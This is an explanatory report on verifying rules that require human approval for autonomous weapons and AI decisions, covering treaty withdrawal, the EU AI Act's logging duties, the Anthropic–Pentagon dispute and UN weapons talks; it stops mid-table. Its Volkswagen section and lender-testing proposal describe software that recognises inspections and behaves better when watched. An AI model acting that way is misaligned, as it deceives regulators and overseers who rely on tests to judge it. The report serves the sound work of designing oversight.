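President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In December, Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States and its allies wanted Russia to destroy the missile, according to The Moscow Times (2019), but talks in January failed. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

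Withdrawal did little at first to punish Russia, which kept the missile and no longer had a treaty to violate. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) had warned that leaving would damage American and allied security, and had proposed better tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe to deny Russia any benefit. But staying in would have left the United States obeying a limit that Russia ignored. Withdrawal ends that disadvantage only if the injured state then builds what the treaty had forbidden. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, but this was only a test, not a deployment. The test used an Mk-41 launcher, which made Russia's old complaint about those launchers look more plausible.

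### When the owner blames a malfunction

The 9M729 missile existed for years, so the United States could keep demanding its destruction. Suppose instead that a state lets its drones attack without human approval for six hours during an offensive, then restores the approval step. By the time the enemy complains, the state is complying again, and there is nothing to destroy. The state says that a faulty update skipped the approval step and that its engineers have fixed the fault.

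Technical excuses can be genuine. In 2007, Albania missed a deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. Inspectors can examine a broken incinerator, but a software fault may leave no trace once somebody has replaced the program.

Counting the failures can help show whether they were deliberate. Suppose a drone's approval step fails by accident once in 10,000 attacks. In an offensive with 2,000 attacks, the chance of three or more independent failures is about 0.1%. But one bad update could make many drones fail on the same night, so a cluster of failures does not prove that anybody ordered them. The failures are more suspicious if they began when the enemy started jamming and stopped when the offensive ended.

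The treaty could require an owner that blames a malfunction to hand over the records and ground that type of drone until outside experts confirm the repair. This would discourage false excuses without anyone having to disprove them. An honest owner has its own reasons to want the fault fixed, but a dishonest one would lose the use of the drones that gave it the advantage. An army in the middle of an offensive might refuse, but its refusal, unlike the original violation, would be visible to everyone.

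Gubrud and Altmann's proposal would also bar commanders and operators from escaping responsibility by citing the weapon's technical limitations. An operator without positive control over target selection would have to refuse to use the weapon.

### Responding without removing the human

| Response | When it hurts the violator | Weakness after a six-hour violation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the rule in reply | At once, if the injured side has autonomous drones ready | Removes the human on both sides |
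| Sanctions | Usually after months | Other states may accept the malfunction story |
| Limits on exports of chips and parts | When stocks run low | Parts still arrive through third countries |
| Publish the evidence | Within days, if the accuser can release it | A state that ignores criticism loses little |
| Prosecute commanders | Often after years | The state may be protecting officers who obeyed orders |

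Sanctions are slow even when the evidence is good. The United States took seven months to impose them over the poisoning of Navalny. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Export limits target the drones more directly, but parts seem to get through easily, judging by the number of American processors that CSIS counted in Russian drones.

Prosecution is appropriate when an officer has switched off the approval step against orders. Gubrud and Altmann would require each state to punish violations under its own law and to make it soldiers' responsibility to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. If the government ordered the violation, its courts are unlikely to convict anyone, but a soldier's report might still give outsiders the evidence they lack.

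Suspending the rule in response is the quickest option and the most dangerous. The wronged state's drones then also attack without approval, so civilians near both armies lose the protection of a human decision, and each new mistake can look like escalation. Suspension may also be illegal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend an agreement after a serious breach, but not the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Gubrud and Altmann leave open whether their treaty would be a security measure, an extension of humanitarian law, or both, and that classification could determine whether states may legally suspend it.

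In the earlier calculation, the threat that both sides would stop complying deterred cheating, so giving it up would weaken deterrence. But if each side replied automatically to every violation, a single fault could end the rule. Suppose both sides answer every violation with a day of autonomous attacks. One of A's drones malfunctions on Monday, B replies on Tuesday, and A treats the reply as a new violation and answers on Wednesday.

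A graduated response would start with steps that leave the human-decision rule in force. After one unexplained attack, the owner would hand over the records and repair the drone. After a second, auditors might check 300 attacks instead of 60, and other states might stop selling parts. The injured side could suspend the rule only after a finding that the violation was deliberate. The suspension would last for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and cover only targets such as incoming drones, where no person is likely to be hit. The agreement would state in advance that such a suspension was not a violation.

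Escalating penalties would work better against repeated small violations than against a single decisive attack. If only one violation in four is penalized, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter a state, and a mild first step will not be. A state that expects to win the war in six hours can also ignore every later step.

Carnegie's advice about the Russian missile is more useful against that state, because it reduces the gain instead of increasing the penalty. Nets, guns and interceptor drones can stop an attacking drone whether or not a person approved its attack. An army with enough of them can limit what an enemy gains by attacking without human approval, while keeping a person in its own decisions to attack.

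## Holding firms to human-decision rules

A government that suspects a company of skipping a required human approval has options that no state has against a rival. It can demand the company's records, enter its offices, protect whistleblowers and impose a fine, and the company cannot retaliate by removing human approval from anyone else's decisions. Mistakes also do less damage, because a court can order a wrongly imposed fine refunded, while a false alarm between rival states may end their agreement.

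A company that breaks the rule saves money each year but pays a fine if the government proves the violation. Suppose a lender with €10 billion in annual sales saves €40 million a year by letting software refuse loans without the required human review. If the fine is 3% of sales, or €300 million, cheating becomes unprofitable once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds about 13%. If the authority typically imposes a tenth of that fine, the lender would save more than it paid even if it were fined every year.

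### Logs and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, lending and policing. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the armed drone. But it is one of the few laws designed to let officials inspect human oversight of software.

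| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Usually does not say that the log must show who approved what |
| 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Usually does not require a person to approve each decision |
| 19 | The developer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | A customer may hold all the logs |
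| 26 | The organisation using the system must assign competent overseers with real authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No outsider has to hold a copy or a hash |

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police and border authorities. For most other high-risk systems, a company could comply with Article 12 and still have no record of whether a person looked at a particular case.

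Brömme lists checks an auditor could make with better records, including whether the approval came before the action and whether anyone recorded an exception before bypassing a control. The Act requires neither the hash chains described earlier nor an independent recorder, so the evidence is the firm's own record, which Sokolov likens to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand the logs if they give reasons. They can inspect a company without warning, and can obtain a high-risk system's source code if they still cannot tell from documents and tests whether the system complies. They must protect trade secrets. Companies dislike this access, but an official who reads a lender's code does not intend to compete with the lender or attack it. A rejected borrower has no general right to the logs under the Act, but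 can ask the lender to explain the software's role in the decision.

Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Giving an authority incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. A company whose logs would expose a breach might therefore prefer to hand over incomplete logs, unless it expects to pay both fines.

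Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. In the Uber case, two years passed between the first ruling and the appeal. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have none to produce when a complaint reaches court.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. The amendment also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Nobody knows how well the logging duties will work, because no company has had to produce a log under them.

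### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Inspectors with full legal powers can still miss software that behaves differently during an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example.

Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, while nobody moves the steering wheel. The software monitored the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and it ran the emission controls fully when these matched a test. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

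In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, and more laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem.

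The researchers published these figures in May 2014, but high emissions on the road did not prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical problems, much as a state might blame a faulty update for an unapproved drone attack. It recalled about 500,000 cars to change their software, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. American officials then refused to approve the 2016 models for sale until Volkswagen explained the difference. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told the regulator that the cars treated emissions differently in tests. The company formally admitted this on 3 September, about 16 months after the road results were published.

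The road test exposed the discrepancy, but the threat of losing sales did much to make the company explain it. No treaty body could bar a state from using its own drones until the state answered its questions.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly 590,000 of them in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty there in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement with owners and regulators worth up to $14.7 billion. Its total costs have exceeded €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, for 40 months and seven years, and in 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers. About 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents, so investigators had to work around missing evidence.

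The first cars had gone on sale in 2008, so even these enormous penalties might not have deterred a manager who expected to leave before anyone noticed.

### A road test for human approval

The road measurements worked because the software could not detect them and the firm being tested did not own the instruments. A regulator could test a human-approval rule under the same conditions.

Suppose a lender says a person reviews every refusal. To test this, a regulator submits 40 invented applications through the lender's ordinary website. In each, the form gives the applicant's monthly income as €420, but the attached payslip shows €4,200. The software reads only the form and recommends refusal, but a person who opened the file should notice the mistake. The regulator then announces an inspection and submits 40 more. If reviewers correct 34 of the mistakes during the inspection but only eight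 in ordinary business, the lender's reviews work better under inspection than in normal use, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road.

An innocent explanation is possible, since people work more carefully when they know someone is watching. The regulator could therefore compare the lender's logs with its payroll. If the lender refuses 3,000 applications a day and employs five reviewers for seven hours each, they have 42 seconds per refusal. If the logs record four minutes per refusal, the lender would need 29 reviewers. The lender could falsify its own staff list, but the regulator could check it against the tax office's figures.

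The lender might also learn to recognise the test. Invented applicants have short credit histories, so software could pick out their files and send them to the most careful reviewer. Volunteers with real histories would be harder to spot. EU product inspectors can already buy samples under a false identity, so secret testing would not be very new in law.

An army could check whether a drone it has bought will strike without human approval by blocking the operator's approval signal during a routine training flight with a dummy charge. The flight should take place away from the manufacturer's usual test range, since software can recognise the location and follow the rule only there. This test protects the army from a dishonest supplier, but it doesn't reassure the enemy, which cannot test the drone and must also worry that the army itself will break the rule.

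### Anthropic and the US defence department

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to limit how a military customer used its AI model, Claude. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department were looser than its commercial terms but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

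On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws.

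The department argues that elected leaders and their commanders, not a company, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out, and that a supplier with objections might make its model fail at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, said Anthropic had proposed in one meeting that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander would have little time to make such a call during a missile attack.

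Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the company knew Claude's failure modes better than the department did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department has a strong case for being free to choose a supplier whose terms it likes, and the California court accepted that it could. Its fear of sabotage is less well founded because, according to the court, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. On 27 August the court struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

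A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the law as covering any supplier that could "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version, and the department could not use old versions forever. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

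Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

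In his assessment, Michael counted it against Anthropic that an executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. This matters for verification because suppliers will ask less often how the army used their models if merely asking can help get them blacklisted.

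### What a supplier can see

A supplier's view of its customer depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can observe | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own servers | Requests, answers, times and accounts | Block requests or close the account |
| A secure cloud with the supplier's filters and cleared staff | Whatever the contract and secrecy rules allow | Change the filters, if the customer permits |
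| A classified network that the supplier cannot enter | Nothing directly; it may hear from contractors or the press | End the contract or withhold the next version |
| A disconnected drone | Nothing during the flight | Nothing during the flight |

Anthropic was in the third position. The California court called Anthropic's limit on military use purely contractual. The company could not see the department's requests to Claude or the risk scores that a monitoring program gave them, so it could not detect a breach of its own rule. The department was blacklisting Anthropic partly because it feared powers that Anthropic did not have.

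OpenAI, a competitor, signed a contract with the department as the dispute came to a head, and claimed to have solved this problem. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says its models will run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared employees involved. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses the models to direct autonomous weapons. It thinks directing such weapons would require a model on the weapon itself.

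Cloud access is better than none, but it shows OpenAI only part of the decision. Suppose military software sends the model pictures of 12 vehicles and asks which is most likely to be a missile launcher, and the model answers "number 7". OpenAI's filter can flag the request as targeting, but OpenAI sees the same answer whether an officer studies it for ten minutes or another program immediately sends a drone to vehicle 7. The model doesn't have to run on the drone in either case. To tell the two cases apart, OpenAI would need records from the next computer in the chain, which belongs to the army.

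The contract's wording also gives the customer much discretion. It bars using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". Since department policy does not generally require a human in the loop, the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force when the two parties signed it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published text and American contract law that it does not. Their reading seems more natural, because the contract gives a date for the directive in a sentence about testing but none for the policy that requires human control.

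Google's terms appear to be weaker still. The Next Web reports that the company confirmed a deal giving the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the contract says the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters on request. Reuters could not verify the terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

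On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use". The department had not given Congress the contract terms by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for them. Warren (2026) also asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and said that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. If she is right, a promise to use a model lawfully does not strengthen a human-decision requirement.

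A supplier can check how its model is used without controlling it. The department could store hashes of requests, answers and approvals with its own inspector general, who has the clearance to read the originals later. Each year, the supplier would receive only a statement of how many cases the inspector checked and how many lacked an approval. The supplier could not switch anything off or learn about an operation. It would have to trust an official of the department it was checking, but it would still have more of a check than Anthropic had.

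### Pledges, auditors, insiders and leniency

Many AI companies have published promises that no customer negotiated. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made from 2023 onwards. The companies averaged a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. They averaged only 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 of them scored zero.

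The study scored what companies had disclosed, so a company can score low because it disclosed little, not because it broke a promise, and can score high because it has good publicity. Several of the commitments are to publish something, which anyone can look up. Outsiders can find much less evidence of whether a company has kept a promise that a person will approve a class of decisions.

Companies can also withdraw a pledge openly. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise from its published principles in February 2025. By April 2026, according to Axios, both Google and OpenAI were again saying they opposed AI for autonomous weapons, while both had Pentagon contracts.

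An outside auditor can inspect a company's internal records, but usually depends on that company for its fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

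That result is encouraging for human-approval rules, because the reforms changed who paid the auditor and did not require a better measuring instrument. But repeating the audit of an approval is less conclusive than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because a second reviewer shown the same case may honestly disagree with the first.

Insiders know things that neither auditor would find. For example, a reviewer who approves 700 files a shift knows whether anyone could have read them. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck and colleagues (2010) found that employees had exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where American law often gives informants a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% elsewhere. The EU's AI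 Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but offers them no reward. An insider who tells the public about a classified weapon may be committing a crime.

Leniency gives companies a reason to report violations they took part in. Under EU competition law, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape its fine entirely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

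The method depends on each conspirator fearing that another will confess first. Suppose a developer and a bank have secretly removed a required human review. Each gains €20 million from keeping quiet and would be fined €100 million if the other confessed. Each does better by confessing first if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to confess. The AI Act offers no immunity for confessing first, though authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company reported its own breach.

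A company that acted alone in removing the human review has no partner that might report it, so leniency would add little to the threat that its own employees will. Leniency would add even less in a military contract if the army had asked the developer to remove the approval step, because the developer would then be confessing to the government that ordered the breach.

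## Verification in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A government can order a lender to keep logs and fine it for losing them, but rival states would have to accept such duties by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They have agreed on much of the language about human control, but apparently not on any way for an outsider to verify that control.

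### How the talks work

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in five separate protocols, the latest from 2003. It has no inspectors. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that by 2023 the group had concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations. The parties then gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a binding protocol could therefore work on the same text as those that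 wanted voluntary guidelines.

The consensus rule makes verification especially hard to agree on, because any state that does not want inspectors near its drones can block a proposal by objecting.

### The texts of 2019, 2025 and 2026

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review the legality of new weapons and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them or hackers will interfere with them. None of the principles covers how one state could tell whether another was following them.

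The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December, is much more detailed. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but leaves each state to check its own compliance.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Who carries it out | What a rival would see |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons and major modifications | The owner | Whatever the owner volunteers |
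| Exchange of practices on legal reviews | States that choose to take part | Perhaps the method, not the result |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | The owner's commanders | Nothing the draft requires |
| Testing, training and steps against automation bias | The owner | Nothing the draft requires |
| Investigation of incidents that may break humanitarian law | The owner | Nothing the draft requires |

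If a programmer deletes the line of code that makes a drone wait for an operator's approval, that is a major change to how the drone selects targets, so under the draft the state should review its legality again. The review may be thorough and honest, but the reviewers work for the state that made the change. They also judge the weapon in general, not whether an operator approved a particular attack.

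The duty to investigate also has a gap, because it covers only incidents that may violate humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight. If a drone attacks a tank without human approval and kills only enemy soldiers, the attack may well be lawful under that law, and nobody would have to investigate the lack of approval.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, "stopped the clock" that evening, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

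The final report does not seem to add an outside check. In den Bosch listed its contents for a preparatory meeting the following week, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The list includes a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility, but no inspections, compulsory declarations or treaty body. If anything, the text moved away from outside checks in its last week, when In den Bosch shortened one of the closing paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

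Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. Turkey also said that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. The second point matters because Turkey, like the United States, has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that makes such reviews compulsory.

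Turkey's statement does not bind other states, and it would exclude less than it seems to, because armies were never likely to hand over source code and the sealed recorders that Gubrud and Altmann propose don't need it. The more serious obstacle is Turkey's position that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, because without one no state would have to install a recorder.

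### What a system "is capable of"

The final report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines this wording. Before the report's adoption, In den Bosch recorded that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. Neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on these criteria but had not adopted them.

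The small armed drone described earlier is therefore an autonomous weapon even if its operators approve every attack. If the test were purpose, the owner could argue that its engineers meant the drone to wait for approval and added the setting for attacking without it only for emergencies. A rival would then have to prove what the engineers intended. The owner cannot use that argument under the capability test, but the capability is still just as hard to detect.

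The report also does not treat the drone's ability to attack by itself as a violation. The duties it describes mostly concern how operators use the weapon, such as exercising judgement over attacks and limiting where and for how long it operates. A rival that proves the drone has this ability shows only that these duties apply. It still has to find out how the operators used the drone each time.

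In den Bosch also clarified what the report means by a "specific group of targets", which is relevant to the earlier case of the scattered tanks. The phrase covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, but not a category from which the system chooses. For example, a brigade determines a group when it sends drones against 12 tanks its aircraft have just spotted, but only names a category when it sends them against any tank east of the river.

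An auditor would need both the written order and the video to tell these cases apart. Even with both, the auditor might not be able to tell whether the tanks the drones found 20 minutes later were the same 12.

Networked weapons are also hard to verify. Earlier drafts described a weapon's components as functionally integrated, whereas the final report requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network, one machine may find a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and that the combination can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can therefore say in advance exactly which machines make up the weapon. A recorder on a drone would miss a choice made by a program at headquarters, so investigators would need records from every machine that helped select the target.

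### What the negotiators removed

The group went through several more drafts after December, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists versions from June, July and 3 September 2026. For the September version, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on manufacturing. As written in December, it would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. They could have kept a few for training and developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them afterwards.

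In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's deletion. It was the paragraph most like a traditional arms control rule, because inspectors can count stocks and watch workers destroy them. But inspectors would have had trouble deciding which drones it covered, since the same drone can often be used both lawfully and unlawfully.

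The larger cuts came on the final day. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats were then unsure whether the group would agree on anything. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed requirements that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack and that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, as well as a provision on ethical considerations.

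The cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua story on the same investigation.

The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions, and neither government answered its questions. Austria's public account is consistent with these sources. A week later, Austria's delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and about fundamental changes that "a few delegations", which the delegate did not name, had introduced at the last minute.

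According to IANS, Human Rights Watch says the final report also lost its references to the design and development of the weapons, and to explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out how a system reached a decision and who was responsible.

Losing traceability and the review of targets probably hurt verification most. If each target had to be reviewed, auditors could have asked for the record of a person looking at a particular truck before the drone attacked it. Under the remaining phrase, "control and human judgement", a state can answer that its commander exercised judgement when approving the mission. Traceability would have required somebody to keep the evidence, although a rival would have needed a further agreement to see it.

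The United States apparently objected less to the practices than to accepting them in an international text. Tan reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to those the diplomats deleted. But the US government was already revising that directive, so its commitment to the practices may not last.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

Many supporters of a treaty considered even the weakened report an adequate starting point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In August, before the final cuts, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

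The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in November. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

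Russia's delegate had given the country's reasons in September, arguing that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. Russia also sees humanitarian advantages in autonomous weapons and wants each state to decide for itself how to keep them under human control.

The United States prefers discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol, according to Løvold. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for instance by making attacks more accurate.

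Austria argued that the technology was advancing too quickly for more talk, and that without common rules states would interpret the law in many different ways. It also said that another round of discussions would not resolve the issues the group had failed to settle in its final week. In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), the Bundestag's research service considered a binding protocol unlikely because of American and Russian opposition.

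The day before the conference opened, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, but a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal during the week.

By Thursday evening, the draft's main provisions were all in square brackets, marking wording that states had not agreed on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority then gave up one point after another. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the prohibitions and restrictions and to the word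 "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, reports that after the conference states will develop an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The reported arguments were about the instrument's legal status and hardly seem to have touched on how to verify compliance.

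### Is a rule worth having if nobody can verify it?

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because no one yet had the technical means to verify one. The commission also expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. But it recommended work on ways to verify future agreements, so it evidently did not consider the problem permanent.

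The commission's technical objection is convincing against a rule on weapons' capabilities but less so against a rule on their use. Gubrud and Altmann think that checks after attacks, as part of their wider package, would suffice except perhaps against strategic threats. Because drones can be jammed and attacks can go unrecorded, such checks would probably reduce a state's doubts about its rival but not remove them.

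Many supporters of a treaty reply that humanitarian law has never depended on inspectors. The Geneva Conventions forbid killing prisoners, and nobody stations a monitor with every platoon. Armies often obey anyway, because they train soldiers to comply, prosecute some offenders and want their own captured soldiers to survive.

The comparison with the ban on killing prisoners is partly fair, since an unverified rule can still change what armies teach and what their lawyers approve. But letting a jammed drone attack without human approval might win a battle, which killing a prisoner rarely does. Humanitarian rules are therefore most informative about attacks in which waiting for approval is only a small military disadvantage.

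The states most opposed to new rules tend to rely on national legal reviews, and the US-led declaration of 2023 also leaves implementation to each state. If every state judges its own weapons, other states have nothing to verify. National reviews can still prevent mistakes, because a lawyer who sees a drone misidentify buses in a test can stop the army from buying it. They do much less to reassure a rival, which sees neither the test nor the lawyer's opinion. Two honest reviewers could also disagree about whether a drone leaves enough room for human judgement.

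### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners often point to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives. Neither treaty has a permanent inspection body. Both require yearly reports to the UN and depend heavily on outside researchers, who publish the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor.

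| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Human-decision rule for drones |
|---|---|---|---|
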